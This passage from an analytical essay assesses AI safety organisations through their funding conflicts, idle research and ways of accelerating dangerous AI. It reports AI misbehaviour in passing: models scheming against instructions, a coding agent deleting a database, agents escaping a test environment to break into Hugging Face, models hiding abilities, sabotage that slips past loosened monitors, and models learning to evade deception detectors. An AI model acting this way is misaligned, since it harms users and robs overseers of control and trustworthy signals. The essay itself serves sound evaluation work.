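Hobbhahn thinks the second kind of transfer became more plausible after late 2024, when researchers began to observe early versions of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models that scheme against their instructions. Ordinary users now sometimes encounter mild forms of these failures, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a database. Customers who already suffer from a mild version of the problem have a reason to pay for work on it. But Hobbhahn says that anyone who expects safety to depend mainly on theoretical breakthroughs should not accept his argument. He also excludes most work on AI governance, because he doubts that it can become a product.

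Hobbhahn sets the same condition in the warning and the later argument. In his comment, he says that founders must make very sure that their business model fits what increases safety. In his essay, he says that safety products are a good idea "if and only if" their incentives fit it too. He has changed his view of how often a business can meet this condition. He now thinks that a few can, most obviously those in monitoring, though he adds that experience has not yet confirmed this.

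Hobbhahn has not withdrawn the warning about rationalisation. The essay describes evaluation companies that move into more profitable capability tests, and monitoring companies whose customers want to use the monitors for the same purpose. Their leaders could say that the extra income will pay for more safety work, or that building any monitor teaches them to build better ones. Hobbhahn admits that such arguments are sometimes true and worries about his own ability to tell when they are. Outsiders will find this even harder to judge. They should look for a case in which a company used what it learned from customers to improve its defences against a dangerous failure.

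One reader of the essay thought a founder should worry less about the first product. Many successful startups change direction, so the founder could build whatever sells and return to safety a year later with more capital and a larger team. Hobbhahn's earlier comment suggests this could fail because the larger team and the new investors may have joined because of the first product.

### Asking what happens when the two conflict

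An assessor can turn these arguments into a short procedure:

1. List everyone who pays, including investors and anyone who supplies free access or computing, with each one's share of the total.
2. Record what each of them rewards, judging by what they have bought, funded or turned down.
3. Find the situations in which this departs from lower catastrophic risk.
4. Describe the most likely conflict in detail and ask what the organisation would do.

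The last step is the conflict test. The best evidence is an earlier occasion when the organisation lost money for the sake of its purpose. A rule its leaders adopted in advance is weaker evidence, and their sincerity is weaker still, since the people in Hobbhahn's examples also start with good intentions.

It also matters how long the organisation could survive if it offended a payer. If income normally covers costs, and the organisation has reserves R, monthly costs C and a payer who supplies a share s of its income, then it has

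months to find a replacement = R / (s × C)

If a company's income matches its costs of $1 million a month and it loses a customer who supplies 40% of that income, $3 million in reserves will cover the shortfall for 3 / (0.4 × 1) = 7.5 months. On the same assumption, a research group with $6 million in reserves and costs of $500,000 a month could cover the loss of a funder who supplies 80% of its income for 15 months. The group depends more heavily on one payer but can afford to refuse that payer for longer.

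| Organisation | Who pays | What they reward | Where this departs from lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant-funded research group | A few foundations and wealthy donors | Work that grant-makers find convincing | Findings that threaten the donors' wealth or favourite theories |
| Seller of monitoring tools | Companies that use AI agents, and investors | Cheap detection of everyday failures, with few false alarms | Rare, deliberate sabotage that no customer has yet seen |
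| Frontier developer | Users, businesses, governments and investors | More capable models, soon and at a low price | Delaying or withholding a model |

For a research group, the test depends on whether its funders share its goal, as Woods assumes they do. Redwood Research's funding shows why this has become harder to judge. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's money came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked. Coefficient has so far relied overwhelmingly on a fortune from Facebook. But TNW expects much of the next money for such work to come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so a fall in AI valuations would also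 shrink the budget for examining AI companies.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that all seven of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and valued each pledge at roughly $5.4 billion. That estimate used a company valuation of $380 billion, so the value of the pledges will change with Anthropic's share price.

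These donors may sincerely want to reduce the risk and still be reluctant to support a group that wants their company to stop. The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The accusation proves little, since a funder can have many reasons to refuse, and Coefficient's chief executive denies that it is "the Anthropic Foundation". Transformer, which reported the accusation, gets most of its own money from Coefficient. Woods is probably right that donors distort work on most research topics only slightly, but the distortion could be much larger when the topic is whether AI companies should slow down. An assessor should ask whether the group has published anything that would cost its donors money if people acted on it.

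A company that sells monitoring tools is likely to face its conflict of interest when it chooses technical settings that few outsiders would notice. Suppose a customer's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000 a day. The customer asks for fewer false alarms, so the engineers raise the threshold for flagging an action. False alarms fall to 100 a day, but the monitor now catches only 20% of carefully hidden sabotage attempts, down from 60%. The customer sees the drop in false alarms the same day but may never learn of the drop in detection, because no agent has yet tried to sabotage its systems.

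The company passes the test if it measures hidden sabotage anyway, tells customers what a monitor that raises fewer alerts will miss, and keeps engineers on the problem when nobody is paying for it. Its staffing over the past year is better evidence than its website. If most of the engineers who worked on hidden sabotage now build dashboards showing which agents finish their tasks fastest, the drift Hobbhahn described has probably begun.

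Customers of a frontier developer such as the invented Halyard do reward some kinds of safety, because no business wants a model that leaks its files. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, argues for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Companies can adopt such measures without much conflict, which is a good reason to develop them, but it also means that adopting them doesn't show what a developer would do when safety is expensive.

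Suppose Halyard's tests suggest that its new model is hiding some of its abilities, and a rival plans to release a comparable model next month. Halyard expects the model to bring in $500 million a month, so a three-month investigation would cost $1.5 billion, plus the customers who leave for the rival in the meantime. Even at a profitable company, investors might not tolerate that. Stratechery's *Anthropic* describes the company's core business as very profitable, but warns that competition may consume all the profits and that investors face endless dilution, as new shares keep reducing the portion each of them owns. A developer that has to keep selling shares must consider how a delay would affect their price.

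Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, which Stratechery also covers, shows that a developer will sometimes resist a powerful customer. Holding back a model that nearly every customer wants would be a much harder test. Stratechery argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Halyard's leaders could reason the same way. If they think they are more careful than their rivals, they can defend almost any release as a way to keep careful people in the lead. An assessor should ask them to name a release they delayed at serious cost. If they can't, the assessor has little reason to expect them to delay this one.

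## Checking whether an idle organisation is really neutral

A nonprofit whose donors want to lower catastrophic risk can still achieve nothing. Orr thought this was the most likely outcome for a new nonprofit, and Woods took some comfort in the thought that a group that achieves nothing at least does no damage. Nobody has properly tested either belief on AI nonprofits, but researchers have spent decades testing a belief similar to Orr's on schools, job training and other social programmes.

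### How often social programmes have no effect

The best tests are randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who receives a programme. The people who miss out show what would have happened without it. Someone judging an AI organisation has no such comparison group, so they have to imagine what would have happened if the organisation had not existed.

The early results were bleak. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987), the sociologist Peter Rossi advised readers to expect any programme's net effect to be zero, and added that better-designed studies were more likely to find no effect. According to the review site Straight Talk on Evidence, he later softened this view but still thought that most rigorous evaluations found little or no effect.

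Later trials mostly support him. 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don’t work?* (2017) gives these figures from David Anderson, who worked on evidence-based policy at a large American foundation:

| Field | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US education | 90 interventions since 2002 | About 90% had weak or no positive effects |
| US job training | Programmes in Department of Labor trials reported since 1992 | About 75% had weak or no positive effects |
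| Google and Microsoft | New products and strategies, in 13,000 trials | 80–90% reportedly had no significant effect |

The last row suggests that ideas fail at companies as well as at charities, but Google and Microsoft find out which of theirs have failed.

The US government has also commissioned 13 large trials of entire federal programmes. According to Straight Talk on Evidence, 11 programmes had either no significant effect on their main aims or a small one that soon faded. Of the other two, job training for poor adults raised earnings modestly, and a residential course for teenagers who had dropped out of high school had a sizeable effect, with participants earning 20% more three years later. Some of the 11 may still have worked in particular places. Head Start, for example, pays for preschools that differ greatly in teaching and hours, so its average effect could be small even if some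 of them work well.

A finding of no statistically significant effect can also mean that the trial was too small to detect one. Eva Vivalt, who founded a group that combines trials of aid programmes, told 80,000 Hours that 60–70% of individual results were not significant. When she pooled trials by type of programme, 70–80% of the types had at least one significant benefit, though not necessarily an important one. Anderson's education figures are less open to this objection because they include only trials large enough to detect a meaningful effect.

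80,000 Hours concluded that perhaps over 80% of individual projects don't have a reasonable effect for their cost and 1–10% do harm, but that the average effect across a whole field is probably positive. One harmful project was Scared Straight, which took young people on prison tours to deter them from crime. GiveWell's *Social Programs That Just Don't Work* cites a nine-trial review that concluded the tours probably increased delinquency compared with doing nothing. The programme still had funding in 2011.

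These results make Orr's claim a reasonable first guess about an unfamiliar nonprofit, but they apply less well to AI. A trial tests one service delivered to many people, whereas an AI research group may have its whole effect through a single decision at one company, which can't be randomly assigned. Researchers have also tested only 1–2% of social programmes, probably the more promising ones. The comparison group in a trial can often use other services, so "no effect" frequently means no better than what was already available. An AI evaluator is idle in the same sense if its tests add nothing to those a developer already runs.

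### What funders and evaluators have found in AI safety

Direct evidence is scarce, and none of it measures an effect on catastrophic risk. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked for public comparisons of what AI safety charities achieve per dollar, and the replies mentioned little beyond some rough models from 2021. One respondent said that such estimates depend on invented inputs, and that the result changes radically when the inputs do. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy added that some kinds of research go out of fashion within a few years, so an estimate can quickly become useless. Austin of Manifund thought people were also reluctant to criticise colleagues in a small field. By April 2026 Manifund had published one such analysis, about people who make YouTube videos on AI safety.

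The fullest retrospective review is several years old. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched for public information on 23 grants from a fund that supports work on AI and other long-term risks. Eleven had done as well as expected or better, six had done worse, and six had left too little information to judge. Between 26% and 52% of the grants therefore did worse than expected, depending on the last six.

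That looks better than the record of social programmes, but Sempere compared results with the funder's hopes. A project can meet those hopes without lowering any risk. One grant supported Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere counted the grant as a success while admitting that nobody knew whether the videos produced researchers, donors or any wider change.

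Two narrower reviews cover only cases the reviewers picked, so neither can show how common failure is. *Review of past grants* describes a $100,000 grant in 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson praised three grants made through his employer, Manifund, though he called his assessments "low-confidence hot takes". One grant of $143,200 helped the research group Timaeus start months earlier, although he thought it would probably have found other money eventually.

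Training programmes have tried harder to measure themselves. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into short research projects, commissioned Arb Research to evaluate it. Holton and Yagudin (2024) found in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. They disclose that Arb's directors had attended the camp.

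Some of those participants would have become researchers anyway, and nobody knows how many. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that one researcher collected more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and, in January 2024, publicly asked others to study that question. The article found nobody who had. MATS, one of the more open fellowships, surveyed its alumni, but only 46% replied and there was no comparison group.

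### Whether developers use outside research

A nonprofit's safety research usually reduces risk only if someone else acts on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A group that invents another good method may therefore change nothing if developers have no reason to adopt it.

Developers do use some work by outside organisations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how companies test whether their models can do AI research. One company used a task from METR, another used METR's open-source benchmark, and a third had METR carry out an additional evaluation. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI leads on risk assessment partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. But METR is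 unusually prominent, and counting only successful cases leaves out the methods that nobody adopted.

No study seems to have followed a full set of safety projects to see which ones developers took up. The nearest substitute is a set of forecasts in FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (July 2026), which covers 18 proposals seeking money. For each proposal, the company's automated forecaster estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a documented action that was based on the new work and required real commitment. For a parliamentary campaign, the action was legislators signing a statement. For a testing tool, it was developers or government institutes reporting that they had used it.

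Without the donor's money, 16 of the 18 proposals had a forecast chance of success below 50%. With full funding, nine still did. Full funding typically raised the chance by 13 percentage points. FutureSearch sells the forecaster, the outcomes differ in difficulty, and nobody will know how accurate the forecasts were until 2029. Still, the forecasts suggest that visible uptake is far from certain, even for proposals that look serious enough to consider.

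### The people an idle group employs

Lantern is a hypothetical research group with ten staff, and its work changes nothing. Without Lantern, eight of them would have had jobs with no bearing on catastrophic risk. The other two would have joined an effective safety group, where each would have lowered the risk by 1 in a million per year of work. Whether Lantern does harm depends on what happens to the work those two would have done.

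| What the two would have done without Lantern | What happens to that work now | Lantern's counterfactual effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| Useful safety research | Nobody does it | +2 in a million |
| Useful safety research | Runners-up do it half as well | +1 in a million |
| Useful safety research | Equally good runners-up do it, and would otherwise have done nothing useful | 0 |
| Jobs with no effect on the risk | Its loss makes no difference to the risk | 0 |
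| Research that speeds up dangerous AI, adding 1 in a million each | Nobody does it | −2 in a million |

Lantern raises the risk in the first two rows, although nothing it produces is dangerous. It is neutral in the third and fourth rows, and does some good in the last simply by keeping two people busy.

To make up for the loss in the first row, Lantern's own work would have to lower the risk by 2 in a million a year, or 0.2 in a million for each of its ten staff. That is a fifth of what each of the two researchers would have achieved elsewhere. A mediocre group can therefore be worthwhile if most of its staff would otherwise have done little to reduce the risk. This is harder if it recruits people who were already determined to work on safety. Such people may be common, since 30% of the MATS alumni who answered its survey said they would have taken part without a stipend.

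The same check applies to donors' money. If Lantern's $2 million would otherwise have paid for useful work, losing that work is a further loss, unless it is the research already counted in the table. The size of the loss depends on whether money or grant-makers' time is scarce. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, expects billions of dollars of new funding for AI safety but too few grant-makers to spend it well. If that happens, wasting grant-makers' time will do more harm than it used to, while wasting money will do less.

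### When an ineffective safety test reassures people

An idle group can also do harm if other people rely on it. Imagine a regulator who thinks a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and who blocks any model above 3%. A nonprofit tests the model and passes it. The regulator believes that the test catches 60% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, so the new estimate is

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2.1%

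and the regulator allows the release. If the test actually catches nothing, the chance of danger is still 5%, and the regulator has let through a model that would otherwise have stayed off the market. The nonprofit has raised catastrophic risk and no longer counts as idle.

Nobody seems to have documented a case of an AI nonprofit misleading a regulator in this way, but the conditions for one exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had described how they manage AI risks, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, warns that regulators have the authority to test frontier models but lack the means to test for the right risks, and that rules without such means create only an appearance of safety. Regulators who lack those means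 have to rely on tests done by others.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside auditors need deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish. An evaluator without that access can still do honest work if it states clearly what it could not examine. The danger is greatest when a company or official repeats the favourable result and drops the qualifications.

### Failures that nobody notices

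*AI safety needs startups* takes a milder view of idle nonprofits. It calls their failures mostly benign, because the research has no impact and the staff lose some time. It contrasts this with a company, which may fail by acquiring vast resources and misusing them. This is surely right as a comparison between the worst a small research group is likely to do and the worst a large AI company could do.

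But the same piece points out that research can fail silently when nobody adopts it, and that funders therefore take larger risks than they realise. While hopeful donors keep an idle research group going, other groups may repeat its mistake. If four groups each spend $1 million on the same dead end because none of them reports the failure, nobody learns anything new from the last $3 million.

Even people who look for failures have reasons to keep quiet about them. Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant but left most of them unpublished, partly because a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a worthwhile risk. This left later applicants with less to learn from. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes safety work that AI developers also leave unpublished, so outside teams have to guess what the developers have already done. A nonprofit may spend a year rediscovering a result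 without ever learning that a developer already had it.

The failure of one group may well be harmless if its staff had few useful alternatives and nobody relied on its assurances. It is harder to say this of a whole field in which many groups fail and few report it.

### Telling idle work from slow work

*Two skillsets you need to launch an impactful AI safety project* (2026) defines impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. A team whose tool has 12 users after six months can see that adoption is poor, even if it responds by adding more features. Poor effectiveness is much harder to see. According to the article, a project can have users, citations and participants without reducing the risk, and its founders may not look closely because they are afraid of finding that they have done harm.

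Looking for named users is a good first check, but finding none proves little. Anthropic reported using a tool from Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, to evaluate Claude 4. FutureSearch found no mention of Transluce's tools in the main reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published on new models since then. Yet FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* says that many developers and government institutes use the tools privately, and that institutions rarely credit outside toolmakers. A donor who finds no citations should ask the group for the name of an engineer who uses its work, then ask that engineer what they would use if it weren't available.

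A changed decision is better evidence of an organisation's effect than use of its work, because a developer can run a test and ignore the result. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says that the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and built a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. It also credits the group's work with prompting two debates in the House of Lords and hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The briefings show only that staff were active, but outsiders can check whether a lawmaker has signed a public statement. FutureSearch checked ControlAI's claim of at least 155 supporters in Britain and Canada, and estimated that 120 to 130 of them met its stricter standard, which counted only individually listed, sitting members. ControlAI is clearly having some effect on politicians, but whether it lowers catastrophic risk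 depends on what they do next.

Another check is to ask who would have to take over the work if the group closed. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 later evaluations. The developers' own reporting on social harms was sparse and often superficial, while academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and rigorously. Much of that work would probably not have happened without these outsiders, though most of it has little to do with catastrophe. The case that Transluce makes a difference is weaker, because Britain's AI safety institute has released a similar tool. If a developer would have to build a replacement, the group at least saves the developer's staff some time, though they might spend it making models more capable.

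Theoretical research may have no users for years, so the most useful evidence about a group doing it is often what it said it would find out, and by when. The first grants to Timaeus were meant to settle whether a new way of studying neural networks was worth pursuing, so a well-supported "no" would also have been a result. Richardson thinks the answer was yes, and the team has since merged into a larger alignment nonprofit. A group that has dropped two ideas in three years and published its reasons has saved other researchers some work. If a group's plan for next year is the same as its plan three years ago, and its staff can't name a result that would make them change it, a donor has good reason to suspect that the group is idle.

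## Tracing how an organisation can speed up dangerous AI

An organisation with users who depend on its work and officials who act on it is not idle, but it can still raise catastrophic risk by making dangerous AI arrive sooner. It may build more capable models, publish safety research that improves products, train people who go on to build AI, design tests that developers try to score well on, attract money and attention to the field, or prompt rivals to speed up. Companies do most of this, but nonprofits can do any of it.

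### Capability research

An organisation speeds up dangerous AI most directly by finding a way to make models more capable and then using or publishing it. Frontier developers and their suppliers do most of this work, and academics publish methods that anyone can copy. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit when Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever developed GPT-1, the first in the series of models that led to ChatGPT.

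To find out whether an organisation has sped up dangerous AI in this way, an assessor should look for a developer that adopted the organisation's method, measure how much the method helped, and estimate how soon someone else would have found it. The last step is the hardest, because nobody has a reason to rediscover a published method.

People who do this work have often given safety as their reason. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, pushed OpenAI to scale GPT-1 up to GPT-2 and GPT-3. He argued that safety researchers needed a model strong enough to discuss human values with them. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Before he left, he released a paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. The paper helped to convince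 academics that AGI was plausible. Amodei may have been sincere, but his reasons don't change how much the work sped up AGI.

### Human feedback and the chatbot boom

Some safety research speeds up AI because people will pay more for a model that does what they ask. The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is rewarded for answers the second one scores highly. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, hoped this would be a step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. They started with simple behaviours in toy environments and moved on to language models. OpenAI used the method in InstructGPT and then in ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022.

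In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his RLHF work from between 2017 and 2020. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also expected safety researchers to cause little capability progress by accident, since they are few and aren't trying to cause any.

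A critic replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. *What just happened?* agrees that RLHF mattered. It cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. It also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was not trained with RLHF and often gave unhinged answers.

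Neither example is a clean test. Accounts of Sydney's training rely partly on an outsider's guess. Christiano had seen direct comparisons between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and its predecessor, which suggested a real but modest improvement. Other readers added that the two models might have learned from different data.

The dispute was over how much ChatGPT accelerated AI and how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. The two sides moved closer on the first question. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that figure. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought AGI forward by one to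 four weeks. The critic thought each extra dollar would hasten AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much more intense.

According to *What just happened?*, AI investment accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. A boom of this size makes the critic's unlikely scenario look more plausible than it did in early 2023, although a later chatbot might have set off a similar one.

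Safety training has also become a routine part of building a model. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Anthropic has had AI agents carry out safety training on other models. The agents' methods improved safety scores without reducing capability, and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. If safer models are usually also better products, few people can do this research without some risk of acceleration. Most seem willing to take that risk. *The case for a negative alignment tax* surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers and found that, when judging their own field, about 70% disagreed that work that might advance capabilities should be avoided.

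Christiano also argued that acceleration could be a benefit. If safety researchers had avoided RLHF, he wrote, there would have been an *overhang*, a stock of easy improvements that developers could later make all at once. Progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later, when models were more dangerous.

*What just happened?* objects that people have used the overhang argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, each time assuming that something else would stay scarce and slow progress later. If people speed up everything, nothing is left to slow progress. Chips were the most plausible remaining shortage, but investors are now spending heavily to relieve it. The argument could still be right in a particular case, but anyone who relies on it should be able to name the shortage and explain why it will last.

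### Goodfire's plan to steer training

Goodfire, a safety company, works on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside an AI model. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The same month, it set out a plan to use interpretability while a model is still learning.

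Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that learns from arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate, because ordinary training can't teach one without the other. Goodfire breaks each change to the model into labelled parts, so that a developer could keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate talk. Simply deleting the unwanted part fails, because the model learns the same habit in another way, but the company says it has algorithms that avoid this. A second AI model could eventually watch every step of training and use a written constitution to decide what the first should learn.

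If the plan works, it could also make AI more capable. Goodfire expects models to learn from fewer examples and developers to get much more out of their computing power, which even a developer with no interest in safety would pay for.

Most critics worried about a different harm. In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, Satya Benson called the plan an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique". Suppose training penalises a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception inside it. The model may stop deceiving, or it may learn to deceive in a way that the detector misses. In the second case, its developer loses a warning and may release the model with more confidence than before. Benson noted that Goodfire's approach differs from this simple version, but didn't know whether the difference was enough.

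Goodfire has some evidence that a detector may still work after being used to train a model. In one experiment, it trained a model to make fewer false statements while running the detector on a frozen copy of the model, and the detector still worked on the trained model. For more general protection, the company suggests using cheap interpretability tools during training and keeping different, more thorough ones for a final examination. It admits that such solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model. It also denies trying to create superintelligence through self-improving AI and says its aim is scientific discovery.

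Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended this kind of research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*. He didn't know whether using the resulting techniques on frontier models would be good overall, but he thought it would be a mistake not to find out. He argued that developers wouldn't adopt them soon because changing their training systems would be a great deal of trouble. One reader replied that the change would take developers a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that one version would be easier than he had suggested. Another reader feared that developers would use any technique that seemed to work unless somebody had already proved that it taught models to hide things.

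A third reader objected only to selling the research to frontier developers, not to the research itself. They couldn't see how else Goodfire's investors expected to earn back more than $1.2 billion. Nanda, who had talked to the company, didn't think this was its main plan, and said that investors sometimes bet on exciting technology without a clear business model. Goodfire tells customers that its platform has two main uses, scientific discovery and the intentional design of models, so training is part of what it sells. A contract with a frontier developer would be the best evidence that Goodfire is speeding up dangerous AI. Whether Goodfire also weakens safety checks depends on whether detectors kept out of training still work afterwards.

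### Epoch AI and the founding of Mechanize

A nonprofit can also speed up AI through the people it trains. Research groups, evaluators and fellowships give their staff and students technical skills, contacts and a reputation that AI companies value. An assessor should find out where these people go next, what they work on there, and whether they would have ended up in similar jobs anyway. Someone who joins a developer to work on security has a very different effect from someone who joins to improve its next model.

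The research group Epoch AI is the most disputed case. In April 2025 one of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, announced a company called Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked at Epoch. The company would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Mechanize described its market as the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the announcement nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to frontier AI all along.

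Much of the argument that followed was about donors. Epoch had taken money from Open Philanthropy and looked for donors and staff on the EA Forum, where many readers want to reduce catastrophic risk. In February 2023 it was raising money to last until September 2025. One forum user asked whether those donors would have given so much in advance if they had known how Epoch's views would change, and whether Epoch should return or redirect the unspent money. The user compared Epoch to a progressive campaign group that becomes moderate while still spending progressives' money. Another user asked whether, by that logic, 80,000 Hours should refund its donors because it had recently decided to concentrate on AI.

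Epoch's defenders replied that its staff had never promised to slow AI down. They said that Epoch set out to understand AI, not to take a side on safety, and that the founders of Mechanize, especially Barnett, had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about risk. One defender disclosed an investment in Mechanize. A more neutral participant pointed out that outsiders didn't know what Epoch had told its funders or whether the grants came with conditions.

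Jaime Sevilla, who still runs Epoch, wrote that he helped start it to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he now supports faster development on balance, though his colleagues hold a range of views. He also wants Epoch's work to be useful to readers whatever they believe, and *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two of the best-known warnings about superintelligence, rely on it heavily.

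Settling the donors' complaint about what Epoch owed them wouldn't show how far Epoch had accelerated AI. That depends partly on whether the three founders would have started a similar company if they had never worked at Epoch, and on whether Mechanize provides anything that developers couldn't get elsewhere. Orr's remark about the many startups selling training environments suggests that Mechanize has plenty of competition, so Epoch may have caused little acceleration through it. Donors who care about acceleration could still ask a research group's leaders whether they want AI to go faster before giving them money.

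### METR's graph

Developers may train their models to score well on a good test of AI, and investors may treat rising scores as a reason to invest. The organisations that speed up AI in this way are mostly evaluators and academics, often working as nonprofits. To show that it has happened, an assessor would need to see a developer's internal goals, a sudden improvement on the tested tasks that doesn't extend to similar ones, or investors' own account of why they invested.

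METR's best-known result is a graph of AI models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's main worry, as David Rein explained in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), is that AI will take over most AI research and progress will become extremely fast. Companies might then fail to notice that their safety tests had stopped working. METR measures models' software and research skills to see how close AI is to taking over this research. But the same skills would enable the takeover, and one reader called the time horizon almost the last benchmark they wanted AI companies to optimise.

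*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) argues that METR's graph probably increases extinction risk. Its author, who once built a task for METR's tests and is now less proud of such work, looked at who uses the graph. In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, cited METR's measurements when they named long-running AI agents as the exponential curve to bet on. An OpenAI employee had joked that global stock markets depended on the graph.

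The essay compares METR's graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chipmakers came to treat it as a schedule and invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do so. The author thinks the graph works similarly and currently helps investors and AI companies more than the public. The criticism does not extend to METR's other work, such as its tests of how easily people can monitor a model, because those encourage developers to make models safer.

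*How to game the METR plot* argues that just 14 prompts dominated discussion of AI in 2025, and that developers could easily train for them because their topics were public.

One reader of *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* replied that METR published the graph in March 2025, after companies had released the models that established the trend. This shows that the graph didn't cause the early part of the trend, but it could still have attracted money later.

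A METR employee, speaking personally, gave a stronger reply. The employee argued that AI companies already believe AI could soon improve itself and openly aim for this, but most of the public doesn't know that. Publishing the graph therefore informs the public more than it informs the companies. If its main effect were to encourage investment in self-improving AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models more autonomous and setting time horizons as goals in their plans. The employee had seen neither. METR had also tried to limit the hype by keeping many tasks private and declining to publish a leaderboard. Someone at a frontier developer added that companies care about long tasks for their own reasons, unrelated to METR's test.

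METR (2026) has also warned against reading too much into the graph. One of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision, and that a time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work by itself.

The critics have shown that investors cite the graph, but not that they invested more because of it. Sequoia had many other reasons to bet on AI in January 2026, including the industry's growing revenue. METR's defenders have little direct evidence either, because the best evidence would be what investors and developers say in private. Unless such evidence appears, a small acceleration in AI development seems likely, but not a large one.

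### Money, publicity and the founding of the laboratories

People can also speed up AI by persuading others that it is worth building. An advocacy group that calls AI the most powerful technology in history gives governments a reason to control it and investors a reason to buy it. Conferences, funders and writers can have the same effect. *What just happened?* describes governance specialists who worked to make US visas easier for AI researchers to get, and others who considered starting a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values. Useful evidence of persuasion would be a case where an investor or official heard the message and then spent money they would otherwise have kept or used elsewhere.

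The most serious accusation of this kind is that the AI safety movement helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It goes further than the complaint about Yudkowsky that Manheim answered, because people in the movement also introduced DeepMind's founders to backers and supported OpenAI at the start. On this account, the founders' ambition also made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general-purpose models when most researchers would have thought it silly.

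In a 2023 discussion, people who accepted some version of this story gave very different estimates of the acceleration:

| Participant | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One who would have preferred a world without the three companies | Quite large, but only about a 3% chance of more than ten years |
| One who was very angry about what had happened | About five years on average |
| One who was surprised that the others' figures were so low | Had thought that people had 10 to 40 years in mind |
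| A sceptic | Less than four years, even if the movement gave AGI research a ten-year head start |

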